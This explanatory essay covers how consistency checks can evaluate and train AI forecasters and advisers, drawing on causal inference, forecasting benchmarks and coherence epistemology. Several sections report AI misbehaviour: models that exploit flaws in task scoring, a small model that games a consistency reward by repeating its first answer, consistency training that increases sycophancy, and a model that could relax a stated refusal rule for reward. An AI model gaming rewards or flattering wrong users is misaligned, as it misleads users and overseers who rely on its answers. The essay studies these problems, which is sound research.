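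Knowledge of the economy can expose the adviser's error. In the toy model, the causes of tight budgets are independent of the causes of the bank's decisions. An evaluator who is confident of this can expect the probability that the bank raises its rate and that borrowing would fall after a rise to equal the product of the two separate probabilities. The adviser believes that the bank raises its rate in 40% of years and that borrowing would fall after a rise in 20%, so the product is 8%. But it gives 20% for both together, because in its model the same inflation causes both. The evaluator can therefore reject the adviser's answers, but only by assuming independence, which the adviser might reasonably dispute.

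### Why observations and experiments may not settle the question

Records of past years would not reveal this adviser's error. Its model matches the toy model exactly on the years when the bank raises its rate, when borrowing falls and when the economy loses jobs. The adviser could have learned its equations from a perfect record of the economy and still be wrong about the rate's effects.

An experiment in which the bank tossed a coin each year to decide whether to raise its rate would reveal the mistake. The toy model predicts job losses after 60% of the rises and in 20% of the other years, while the adviser's model predicts 40% in both cases.

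Some counterfactual errors survive even a perfect experiment. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example with a medical treatment, which works as follows after a slight change of notation. A fair coin decides whether a patient gets the treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0). The patient then recovers (Y = 1) or dies (Y = 0). A hidden factor U, which acts like a second fair coin, also matters. There are two candidate models:

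- Y = U. The hidden factor alone decides who recovers.
- Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. The treatment saves patients with U = 0 and kills those with U = 1.

| Hidden factor | Y = U, treated | Y = U, untreated | Y = X xor U, treated | Y = X xor U, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | Dies | Dies | Recovers | Dies |
| U = 1 | Recovers | Recovers | Dies | Recovers |

In both models, half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated ones, so a trial of any size would find no effect on the recovery rate. If Y = U, the treatment affects no one, but if Y = X xor U, it determines whether each patient recovers, helping as many patients as it harms.

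The models disagree about the probability that a patient would recover with the treatment and die without it. This probability is 0 if Y = U and 1/2 if Y = X xor U. For a patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies that the patient would certainly have died without it too, while the second implies that the patient would certainly have survived.

Tian and Pearl's limits on such probabilities, applied to this trial, are 0 and 1/2, and the two models give these two extremes. If some patients follow one model and the rest follow the other, the probability can take any value in between. An adviser could therefore give any probability that the dead patient would have survived without the treatment and, with suitable answers to the related questions, still obey every axiom and match every possible experiment.

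This situation is typical, by the causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues. Pearl's hierarchy has three levels: what one sees, what happens when one intervenes, and what would have happened in a case that in fact went differently. In the toy model, the probabilities of one third, one fifth and zero for job losses without a rate rise belong to these three levels. The theorem shows that for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model picked at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

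To prove the theorem for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, Bareinboim and colleagues change how responses to different interventions are paired in a small part of the population, while keeping the overall frequencies under each single intervention the same. In one of their medical examples, the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure rises by 0.005, and no observation or experiment on the model's variables could detect the change.

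Experiments do settle all counterfactuals in some models. If Y copies X, for example, an experiment shows that Y always equals X, so no hidden factor can change any counterfactual answer. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) notes that the same is true of any fully deterministic model, with no uncertainty about the background. Observations alone, however, never determine the results of all experiments.

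Some counterfactual questions can still be answered despite the theorem. In the toy model, three population figures were enough to show that the economy would have kept its jobs in the economist's year. An added assumption can also settle a question that the data leave open. If the treatment never kills anyone, equal recovery rates mean that it never saves anyone either, so the probability that it makes the difference is 0.

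De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues make an assumption of this kind for their image generator, requiring that a change in the causes preserve the order of individuals. In the simplest case, someone taller than 80% of people on one diet would also have been taller than 80% of people on another. They also assume that no hidden influence affects both the causes and the outcome. Given these assumptions and some technical conditions, the data determine a single answer to each counterfactual question. But the trial results fit Y = U and Y = X xor U equally well, so an evaluator would need other evidence for such an assumption, such as knowledge of how the drug works in the body.

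*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It gives a mathematical reason why, at least in the worst cases, a system can learn to predict observational data without learning what interventions do. Language models also learn from reports of experiments, which can correct some mistakes about interventions. But even a model that had learned the results of every trial ever run could still be wrong about what would have happened to the patient who died if they had been treated differently.

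### Which errors the checks catch

Whether a check catches an error depends on how the error spreads across related answers. The adviser that answered 0.7 and 0.5 overestimated the probability of job losses by 0.5 and leaned towards "yes" by 0.1 on both questions. The table separates these two errors and adds a third, an error on a single question. The last column gives the minimum squared error that an evaluator can infer from the contradiction.

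| Error | Jobs lost (true answer 0.1) | Jobs kept (true answer 0.9) | Squared error | Minimum the check reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimates job losses by 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Leans towards "yes" by 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Both of these | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Answers one question 0.2 too low | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

A bias towards "yes" depends on how the question is worded, so it raises the probability the AI gives to both an event and its opposite. The negation check therefore reveals all of it. The correction to 0.6 and 0.4 removes all of this bias but none of the overestimate of job losses.

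Other checks can miss the same bias. Two wordings of a question that both invite "yes" get the same inflated answer, so the adviser passes the paraphrase check. It also passes the check that P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B), because the bias adds the same amount to both sides. An evaluator who suspects a particular bias should therefore choose a rule in which it does not cancel out. For example, an adviser that moves each answer halfway to 50% passes the negation check. The evaluator can detect this bias by asking about three parties, exactly one of which will win. If each party has a one-in-three chance, the adviser's answers are about 42% each and add up to 125%.

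Sometimes the pattern of inconsistencies shows the direction of a bias. Fluri and colleagues tested a language model that predicts whether the facts of a legal case amount to a human rights violation. They reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight, keeping its meaning. The rewording changed the prediction in 50% of cases where the model had first predicted no violation, but in only 7% of cases where it had predicted a violation. They took this as a sign of a strong bias towards predicting violations.

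If the random errors in two answers are independent and equally large on average, the negation check can detect half of the expected squared error, because that half changes the total of the two probabilities. The other half raises one probability and lowers the other by the same amount, so the check can't distinguish it from a different belief.

Larger sets of linked questions expose more of the noise. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 basic questions, for example, involve only four ranges of returns. Three numbers determine a distribution over four ranges, so the 14 answers must satisfy 11 independent equations. About 79% (11/14) of the expected squared error from independent noise would therefore show up as incoherence.

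Consistency checks cannot detect a false belief that all the answers share, however many questions the evaluator asks. Suppose an AI adviser overestimates the harm that interest rate rises do. It then gives too high a probability that a rise would lead to job losses, too low a probability that the economy would keep its jobs after a rise, and too high a probability that a rise would determine whether jobs are lost. These answers are all wrong, but they pass the checks because they fit a single probability distribution.

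Consistency checks can detect the same false belief if the adviser holds it only some of the time. Suppose the adviser gives job losses a probability of 0.1 in half its sessions and 0.6 in the other half. If it is asked for the probability of job losses in a session of the first kind and the probability of no job losses in a session of the second, it answers 0.1 and 0.4, which add up to 0.5 instead of 1. An adviser that always gives 0.6 is less accurate on average but never contradicts itself. A fall in the number of contradictions can therefore mean that the adviser now gives the wrong answer every time.

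Once the outcomes of events are known, an evaluator can look for shared false beliefs by testing calibration, or whether events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time. Andrews notes that a model can be coherent but poorly calibrated, or well calibrated on many events but incoherent.

### How many questions it takes to find a rare contradiction

Errors that consistency checks can catch may still be too rare to find easily. When Fluri and colleagues rotated and reflected chess positions, Leela Chess Zero's ratings differed by more than 0.75 in only 0.02% of cases.

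Suppose an adviser fails on 0.02% of question sets and the evaluator picks sets at random. The probability that n sets contain no failure is 0.9998ⁿ. With 1,000 sets this is 82%, so the evaluator would probably find nothing. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, n must satisfy

0.9998ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = log 0.05 / log 0.9998 ≈ 15,000.

As a rule of thumb, the number of sets needed is 3 divided by the failure rate, so a failure rate of 1% requires about 300 sets.

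A composition check on borrowing and jobs uses three questions per set, so 15,000 sets require 45,000 answers. The chess check used eight ratings per position, so the same number of sets would require 120,000 ratings. A computer can produce that many questions, but people cannot write and check them by hand.

When real failures are this rare, mistakes in automatically written questions can outnumber them. On average, 15,000 sets contain three real failures. If the program that writes the questions makes a logical mistake in 0.1% of sets, 15 sets will be faulty, and most of the apparent contradictions may come from these mistakes.

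Guided search can reduce the work. In chess, it found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did. At nine times the hit rate, about 1,700 sets would be enough.

By the same rule of thumb, an evaluator who finds no failure in n random sets can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Fluri and colleagues found no difference above 0.75 in Leela's evaluations when they mirrored 400,000 positions from real games, so the rate of such differences is probably below 0.00075%. That limit applies only to the mirroring check and to positions like those in the database, so Leela could still give a position and its mirror image the same wrong evaluation every time.

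## Training and correcting models for consistency

A developer who finds contradictions in an adviser's answers can try to remove them by changing the prompt, adjusting the answers afterwards or training the model. The adviser will then pass more checks, but this helps the economist only if its answers also become more accurate. A check may also become less informative once a developer has used it to change the adviser's answers.

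### Prompting for consistency

Fluri and colleagues tried the cheapest method, a change of instructions. For the negation check, they told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question first and then answer both together. A model might be asked in one session whether women will hold more than half of US Senate seats in 2035, and in another whether they will hold half or fewer. With the new instructions, it works through the same pair of questions both times. For the paraphrase check, they told the models to reduce each question to a standard wording and answer that. The table gives the share of question sets with a strong violation:

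| Model and instructions | Negation | Paraphrase | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original | 52.6% | 30.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5, negation instructions | 37.1% | 41.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrase instructions | 44.0% | 37.5% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4, original | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4, negation instructions | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4, paraphrase instructions | 12.6% | 14.4% | 62.7% |

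The negation instructions improved results on the negation check, where GPT-4's strong violations fell from 19 of 175 pairs to 5. But both models did worse on the paraphrase check. On Bayes' rule, GPT-3.5 improved and GPT-4 got worse, though Fluri and colleagues do not consider these changes significant. There were only 51 sets of questions, so the rise in GPT-4's violation rate from 58.8% to 68.6% amounts to five sets.

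The paraphrase instructions failed even on the paraphrase check. The models did not always arrive at the same standard wording, and the extra instructions may have confused them. Fluri and colleagues could not measure how either set of instructions affected accuracy, because the events had not happened yet.

### Correcting forecasts by arbitrage

Paleka and colleagues built a correction into the forecaster itself. Their ArbitrageForecaster answers a question in three steps:

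1. Write one or more related questions, such as the opposite of the original.
2. Ask an ordinary forecaster each question separately.
3. Find the consistent probabilities that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit under the arbitrage measure, and return the one for the original question.

If the ordinary forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, for example, ArbitrageForecaster returns about 45% for the event.

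The corrected answers can still contradict one another. Suppose the ordinary forecaster gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three wordings of one question. When asked the first wording, ArbitrageForecaster may use the second as its related question and return about 55%. When asked the second, it may use the third and return about 65%, so the two answers still differ by 10 points.

One remedy is to run the procedure again on the corrected forecasts. But if each correction needs one extra question, every further round doubles the number of ordinary forecasts, so four rounds take 16.

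Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tested the method only with GPT-4o-mini and on three of their ten rules. The method made the forecaster more consistent on the rule it targeted, and further rounds helped more. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved consistency on both. However, neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

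Moving to consistent probabilities can improve the total score for a group of answers whatever happens, but individual answers can still get worse. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one answer from each group, which can explain the lack of an accuracy gain. If the event in the first example happens, changing its forecast from 50% to 45% makes that forecast worse. The forecast for the opposite event improves in that case, moving from 60% to 55%, but ArbitrageForecaster discards it.

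### A supervising model that reads the reasoning

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar difficulty, which is that making forecasts consistent can make an individual forecast less accurate. For example, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, this correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, it makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right.

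The two numbers alone do not show which forecast deserves more trust, but the reasoning behind them might. Perhaps one rests on disputes within the candidate's party and the other on national polls. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained a second model to read the forecaster's reasoning and reconcile the forecasts:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a cluster of questions around each original one. The cluster contains the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of events in which each implies the next. Including the original, a cluster has about seven questions on average.
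2. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, answers each question separately and gives its reasons.
3. A smaller supervising model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reads the questions, forecasts and reasons for the whole cluster and produces a new forecast for each question. The new forecast is the probability it assigns to the word "yes", divided by the total it assigns to "yes" and "no".

Another language model rejected clusters with faulty logic. Yuan and colleagues then checked 150 of the accepted clusters by hand, 50 for each kind of relation, and found no mistakes.

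They trained the supervising model to minimise

0.33 × (Brier score) + 0.34 × (distance from the first forecasts) + 0.33 × (inconsistency).

The Brier score covers only the original questions, whose real outcomes were known. The distance is the mean squared change from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which discourages unnecessary changes. The inconsistency term averages three kinds of penalty:

- For an event and its opposite, (p₁ + p₂ − 1)².
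- For a set of alternatives, the square of the difference between their total probability and 1.
- For a series of events, five times the average amount by which an event's probability exceeds that of the next, broader event.

The questions came from ForecastBench. The training questions had all resolved by the end of February 2026. The test questions appeared between 10 May and 5 July 2026, after the release of both models, so neither model could have learned the outcomes in training. Of the test questions, 243 came from prediction markets and 1,344 were about published data, and each group counted for half of the score.

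The supervising model reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.1517 to 0.1375. The squared error in the sums fell by 89% for opposite events and by 90% for sets of alternatives. Violations of the order of nested events fell by 82.5%.

Questions about opposite events show one way reconciling answers can help. The same outcome settles a question about an event and a question about its opposite, so a consistent forecaster would get the same Brier score on both. GPT-5.1 scored 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their opposites. The supervising model lowered the score on the opposites to 0.141, although those answers were never scored against outcomes during its training. A user who asked about the opposite event would have gained twice as much from the correction as one who asked the original question.

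### Where the gain in accuracy came from

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with simpler ones and with versions of itself that lacked one component. The table shows the change from GPT-5.1's first forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
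| Projection onto the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Pushing every forecast away from 50% | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Full method without the inconsistency term | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Full method without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Full method without related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
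| Untrained GPT-5.1 as supervising model | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |

Perfect consistency did not by itself make forecasts much more accurate. Projection removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. That gain was not guaranteed, because Yuan and colleagues scored only the original question in each cluster. GPT-5.1 also reached perfect consistency when it received the first forecasts and a list of the rules, but its forecasts became 4% worse. A ranking by consistency would put these two methods joint first.

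The reasoning mattered most for accuracy. Without it, the supervising model was almost as consistent as before but kept less than a third of its improvement in the Brier score. Removing the inconsistency term made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.70), and neither did replacing the related questions with ten runs of the original question (p = 0.78). Yuan and colleagues regard all three components as necessary for improving consistency and accuracy together. Their results show that the model could become much more consistent without a measurable loss of accuracy, but not that consistency contributed to accuracy.

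Averaging ten forecasts of the same question gave a 6.6% improvement, and the difference between this and the full method could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The difference between the full method and the untrained GPT-5.1 that read the whole cluster and its reasoning could also be due to chance (p = 0.17). It is therefore also uncertain how much the special training added to accuracy.

For the economist, the most important limitation is that the formula uses real outcomes. There is no outcome for the year in which the bank left its rate alone, so a developer who trained only on such questions would have to drop the Brier score from the formula. The other two terms favor consistent answers close to the original ones, which is roughly what projection already provides. A supervising model trained on ordinary forecasts might still help with counterfactual ones, but Yuan and colleagues did not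 test this.

### Training on outcomes alone

If better forecasters tend to contradict themselves less, training a model to forecast well might make it more consistent without any consistency reward. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions written from news articles, plus 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. A typical news question asks who will become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The model names a person and gives a probability q that the answer is right. Its reward is

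- 1 + 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right
- −q² if the answer is wrong.

The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to guess. Adding it to the reward cut how often the model answered "Unknown" with a probability near zero from about 40% of the time to about 4%.

Nothing in the reward compares one answer with another. Chandak and colleagues nevertheless found fewer contradictions when they gave the trained model Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. Under the arbitrage measure, the average violation changed as follows:

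| Check | Change after training |
|---|---|
| And | −75% |
| Consequence | −67% |
| Paraphrase | −33% |
| But | −31% |
| And–or | −25% |
| Expected evidence | −18% |
| Conditional | −15% |
| Or | −12% |
| Double conditional | −3% |
| Negation | +46% |

Across all ten checks, violations fell by 15% under the arbitrage measure and 4% under the frequentist one. (The main text of the paper gives 44% and 19%, but the results for the individual checks average out to the lower figures.)

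Training on outcomes made the model more consistent with most rules but less consistent with the simplest one, that forecasts for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. The reward scored each question separately, so it didn't directly penalize breaking that rule. Yuan and colleagues' version without an inconsistency term also became more consistent, by a larger margin, but their supervising model was given the related forecasts side by side.

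### Looking for truth without labels

Some researchers have tried to use consistency in place of known answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), looks for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a text. For each yes-or-no question, the method records the activations for the question followed by "yes" and for the question followed by "no". A simple formula, called a probe, turns the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the answer is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the average of

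(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

as small as possible. The first term is a negation check. The second excludes a probe that says 50% to everything, because one of the two probabilities must be close to 0.

Training the probe does not require correct answers. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than asking the models directly. But it only sorts answers into two groups, and the formula does not indicate which group is true.

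Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) objected in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that many properties besides truth satisfy the same formula. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question that mentions a bank, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to every other question. Both terms would then be exactly zero, although the probe has learned nothing about the answers. The same is true of any other property that some questions have and others lack.

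This also happened in practice. When Farquhar and colleagues added the word "banana" to half the prompts and "shed" to the other half, the probe often learned to tell the two words apart. When they added the opinion of a fictional character, it could learn to predict that opinion.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), uses a stricter kind of coherence. Its algorithm searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", in which the model can predict each label from all the others. Giving every example the same label could satisfy this condition, so the algorithm also penalises logical contradictions, such as marking two solutions to the same maths problem as correct when they reach different results.

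Wen and colleagues then trained models on the labels they had found. On maths solutions and common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on the correct labels. On judging which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, it worked better than training on labels from paid human annotators.

The method depends on which concepts are already salient in the model. When Wen and colleagues chose an arbitrary target, a preference for poems about the sun, the method did no better than chance. This answers part of Farquhar and colleagues' objection, since an arbitrary property is unlikely to make the labels predict one another. But a mistaken theory that the model has learned thoroughly could make the labels predict one another as well as a correct theory would.

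### The case for a consistency reward

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train language models for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when one compares answers. A model may agree with a user who favours a rate rise and with another who opposes it, for example, and each reply may look reasonable by itself. They propose to maximise

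L + λ × (average of φ),

where L is the model's score under ordinary training, φ is 0 for a consistent group of answers and −1 for an inconsistent one, and λ sets how much consistency counts.

The main practical argument from Pres and colleagues is that recognising a contradiction is often easier than writing the correct answer, so a developer can produce a training signal even for questions that nobody can answer. They also hope that training a model on some relations will make it respect others, much as training on a limited set of instructions makes it better at following new ones. The results for prompting and ArbitrageForecaster are not encouraging on this point, although neither method changed the model itself.

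Andrews proposes penalizing a model by the guaranteed profit from the best Dutch book against its answers. The model still incurs this penalty if its answers satisfy a few selected rules but violate the rest.

But training can remove a contradiction in many ways, and the penalty does not favour the true probabilities over other coherent ones. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalty only alongside other training signals. Similarly, Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary score L in their formula because a model trained only for consistency might learn to give vague, cautious answers that never conflict.

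The same ambiguity arises when a developer trains a model to follow its own stated rules. *Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards a model when its stated rules correctly predict its behaviour. If a stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but the model complies, training can make the model either refuse such requests or relax the rule. Either change earns the reward, though the developer may want only one of them.

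### When training reinforces a fault

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already faulty. They trained open-weight models to misbehave in known ways, producing 108 faulty models, and then applied seven methods that train a model to give consistent answers. One method generates three answers and trains the model on the one it is most confident in. Another keeps an answer only if the model gives the same one in a different format. These methods reward consistency in general, not following causal or probability rules.

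The results depended on the fault. Some models had learned to exploit flaws in how a task was scored, and the two most effective methods reduced this in 80% of runs. Others had learned narrow bad habits, such as giving risky financial advice, that spread to unrelated topics. The best methods reduced this in about three-quarters of runs.

But every method more often increased than reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the test, a user might say that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6, and ask for confirmation. Depending on the method, 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, whereas a method with no systematic effect would reduce it in about 50% of runs.

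According to Africa and Mani, generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to show it. Generating more answers strengthens either effect. If half of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than honest ones, the highest-scoring of three answers is honest only when all three are. That happens one time in eight, so 87.5% of the selected answers are sycophantic.

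Selection does not explain all of their results, because much of the reduction in the other faults also occurred when they trained a model on its own answers without selecting among them. A developer who saw those faults decline could easily give consistency too much credit.

### Keeping a check useful after training

Paleka and colleagues found their correlations between consistency and accuracy in forecasters not trained on the checks. Training can break this link. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, the GPT-5.1 correction had no violations but a worse Brier score than the forecasts it corrected. Earlier, a small Llama model learned to earn a consistency reward by repeating its first answer.

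Paleka and colleagues expect that many kinds of check will be harder for a model to pass than one kind if it lacks a consistent picture of the world. They suggest choosing rules at random for each question during training, or having a second AI system look for questions on which the model will contradict itself. Andrews makes a similar suggestion. Both methods would make tricks that work on only a few checks less rewarding, but the model would still be trained to pass the checks.

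Developers can also hold some kinds of check back from training and use them only as tests. Yuan and colleagues tested their model on new events, but with the same three kinds of rule that they had used in training, so the large fall in violations does not show that it would handle conditional probabilities any better. A test with Bayes' rule would check this directly. In Fluri and colleagues' experiment, instructions made GPT-4 more consistent on negation, but the paraphrase check revealed that the improvement was narrow.

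If the training penalty is the full Dutch book program, it already uses every probability rule for the answers it covers, so the developer has to hold back whole topics and ask about them in separate sessions. A held-back check gradually becomes less useful if the developer keeps choosing the model version that does best on it. At least one set of questions should therefore stay unused until the final version is ready.

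No held-back check can detect a false belief that is consistent with the model's other answers, so the developer should report accuracy on questions with known outcomes alongside the consistency scores.

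## When agreement among answers is evidence of truth

An adviser that draws all its answers from a single wrong causal model passes every consistency check, so a passed check does not prove the answers right. It may still be a reason to trust them more. How much more depends on how likely the answers would be to agree if they were wrong.

### Two reporters who agree

Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely at the start. A reporter gives the right answer 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. Two such reporters work independently and give the same answer. This can happen in two ways:

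- Both are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Both are wrong and pick the same wrong answer, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/9 ≈ 0.0044.

The shared answer is therefore right with probability 0.64 / 0.6444 ≈ 0.993. If the second reporter always copies the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.8. If the second reporter copies even a tenth of the time, the probability is 0.965, so a shared answer is wrong about five times as often as with full independence.

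The number of possible answers also matters. On a yes-or-no question, two reporters who are both wrong always give the same answer, so the probability that an agreed answer is true is only 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.941.

Agreement is not evidence of truth if the reporters only guess. A guesser names each of the ten answers equally often, so two guessers who agree are right 10% of the time, the same as one guesser alone. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that independent witnesses who tell the same story can make it highly probable, but only if each has some initial credibility. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that their agreement can do this even if they have none. Olsson (2025) explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* that Lewis was right under the standard definition of independence, which is that once we know the truth, we learn nothing more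 about one report from the other.

Each independent report multiplies the odds in favour of the answer it names by a factor that depends on the reporter's reliability. In the example, a reporter names the right answer with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.2/9, so the factor is 36. The odds start at 1 to 9, rise to 4 to 1 after one report and reach 144 to 1 after two. For a guesser the factor is 1, so the odds stay the same however many guessers agree.

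### Several answers from one adviser

The economist's adviser is closer to the reporter who copies. Separate conversations stop it from reading its earlier answers, but the same trained model produces every answer. If the model overestimates the harm from rate rises, it will do so in every conversation. An economist who learned that one answer was wrong would then expect the related answers to be wrong in a matching way, so the errors are not independent.

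Asking the same question again adds even less evidence, because a model may repeat itself, as Andrews and Sarkar's main model nearly always did. Adding randomness may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the code a language model wrote varied less than the code in its training data, and neither new prompts nor more random sampling fixed this.

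A passed check is still evidence against one kind of error, which is improvisation. Suppose the economist thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser works from a correct picture of the economy, a 20% chance that it works from a settled but wrong one, and a 30% chance that it makes up each answer separately. An adviser with a settled picture always passes, while one that improvises passes a fifth of the time. After one passed check, the probability of a correct picture rises to

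0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66.

More passed checks of the same kind bring the probability of the correct picture closer to 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71, but never above that. They can rule out improvisation, but they don't change how probable the correct picture is relative to the settled wrong one.

### Whether more coherent stories are more probable

If the statements in one story support one another more strongly than those in another, one might expect the first story to be more likely to be true. Philosophers call this support coherence, but "mutual support" is a clearer name here because "coherence" can also mean that a single probability distribution could produce a set of numbers.

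Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of mutual support always ranks the more probable story higher. This is true even when the reports are independent, each has some credibility, and the two stories start out equally probable and come from equally reliable reporters. They found pairs of stories, each made of three statements, whose ranking by probability depends on how reliable the reporters are. Whichever story a measure ranks higher, the other is more probable at some level of reliability.

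An example on the same plan has a loose story and a tight one. Three independent reporters each vouch for one statement of the story. The table gives the probabilities before anyone reports:

| Story | All three true | Exactly two true | Exactly one true | None true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

The tight story's statements are mostly either all true or all false. One common measure of mutual support is the probability that all the statements are true divided by the probability that at least one is. It is 0.67 for the tight story and 0.2 for the loose story.

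Let x be how often a reporter vouches for a false statement, relative to a true one. After all three reports, the probability that the whole story is true is

- 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8x²) for the loose story
- 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1x + 0.7x³) for the tight story.

With poor reporters (x = 0.5), the tight story is more probable, at 0.59 against 0.50. With very good ones (x = 0.05), the loose story is more probable, at 0.990 against 0.975. Good reporters seldom make even one mistake, and the loose story is false only if two of them are wrong, while the tight story can be false when only one is.

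Erik Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005. He considered two witnesses who say the same thing, held fixed the probability that each is reliable, and let the prior probability of their claim vary. Suppose each witness either knows the culprit or names a suspect at random. Some measures count agreement on one of ten suspects as stronger mutual support than agreement on one of two. If each witness has a 50% chance of knowing, the shared answer is more likely to be true with ten suspects (0.93) than with two (0.90). But if the chance is only 10%, it is less likely with ten (0.33) than with two (0.60).

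Defenders of coherence reply that a guide can be useful without being infallible. According to Olsson, Staffan Angere found in computer simulations that, for almost all the established measures of coherence, more mutual support usually went with a higher probability of truth. Angere's *Coherence as a heuristic* (2008) treats the measures as rules of thumb for people with partial knowledge, though he found conditions in which they performed about equally well and no better than the prior probability alone. In *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals. They argue that coherence is probably our best available guide when we lack more direct evidence.

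The economist is in that position, but the theorems already assume that reports are independent, and even then mutual support is an imperfect guide to truth. Shogenji, in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, notes that in a simple model, the prior probability and the support from each separate report determine the final probability, so coherence adds nothing. The defenders' case therefore fits a panel of separate advisers better than several answers from one adviser.

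### Weighting human forecasters by coherence

Different people have different beliefs, though their errors are not fully independent. Researchers have used these differences to improve group forecasts. They ask each person several related questions, adjust the answers to make them coherent, and give more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment.

Suppose Ann gives a rate cut a 70% chance and no cut a 30% chance, while Ben gives 40% and 90%. Their average forecast for a cut is 55%. Ben's nearest coherent answers are 25% and 75%, which would lower the average to 47.5%. If his contradiction also reduces his weight to a third of Ann's, the weighted average is about 59%. This method can be used without a record of how well Ann and Ben have forecast before.

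Predd, Osherson and colleagues developed a way to combine forecasts from experts who contradict themselves or skip questions (*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, 2008). It improved group forecasts about sports and the economy. Karvetski, Olson and colleagues extended the approach by using each person's related forecasts to improve the group's probability for a single event (*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, 2013).

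The largest test used nearly half a million probability estimates about the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 people. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting people by their likely credibility gave significantly more accurate forecasts than weighting everyone equally. Both methods made the forecasts coherent, so the gain came from the weights. But with so much data, even a small gain can be statistically significant.

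These studies support using coherence to compare people, but they do not show that a coherent person is right. The correlations between consistency and accuracy similarly support using consistency to compare AI forecasters.

### Errors that language models share

The economist could ask several AI advisers from different companies the same question. Their agreement would be strong evidence if they made independent mistakes, but research from 2025 and 2026 found that they often make the same ones.

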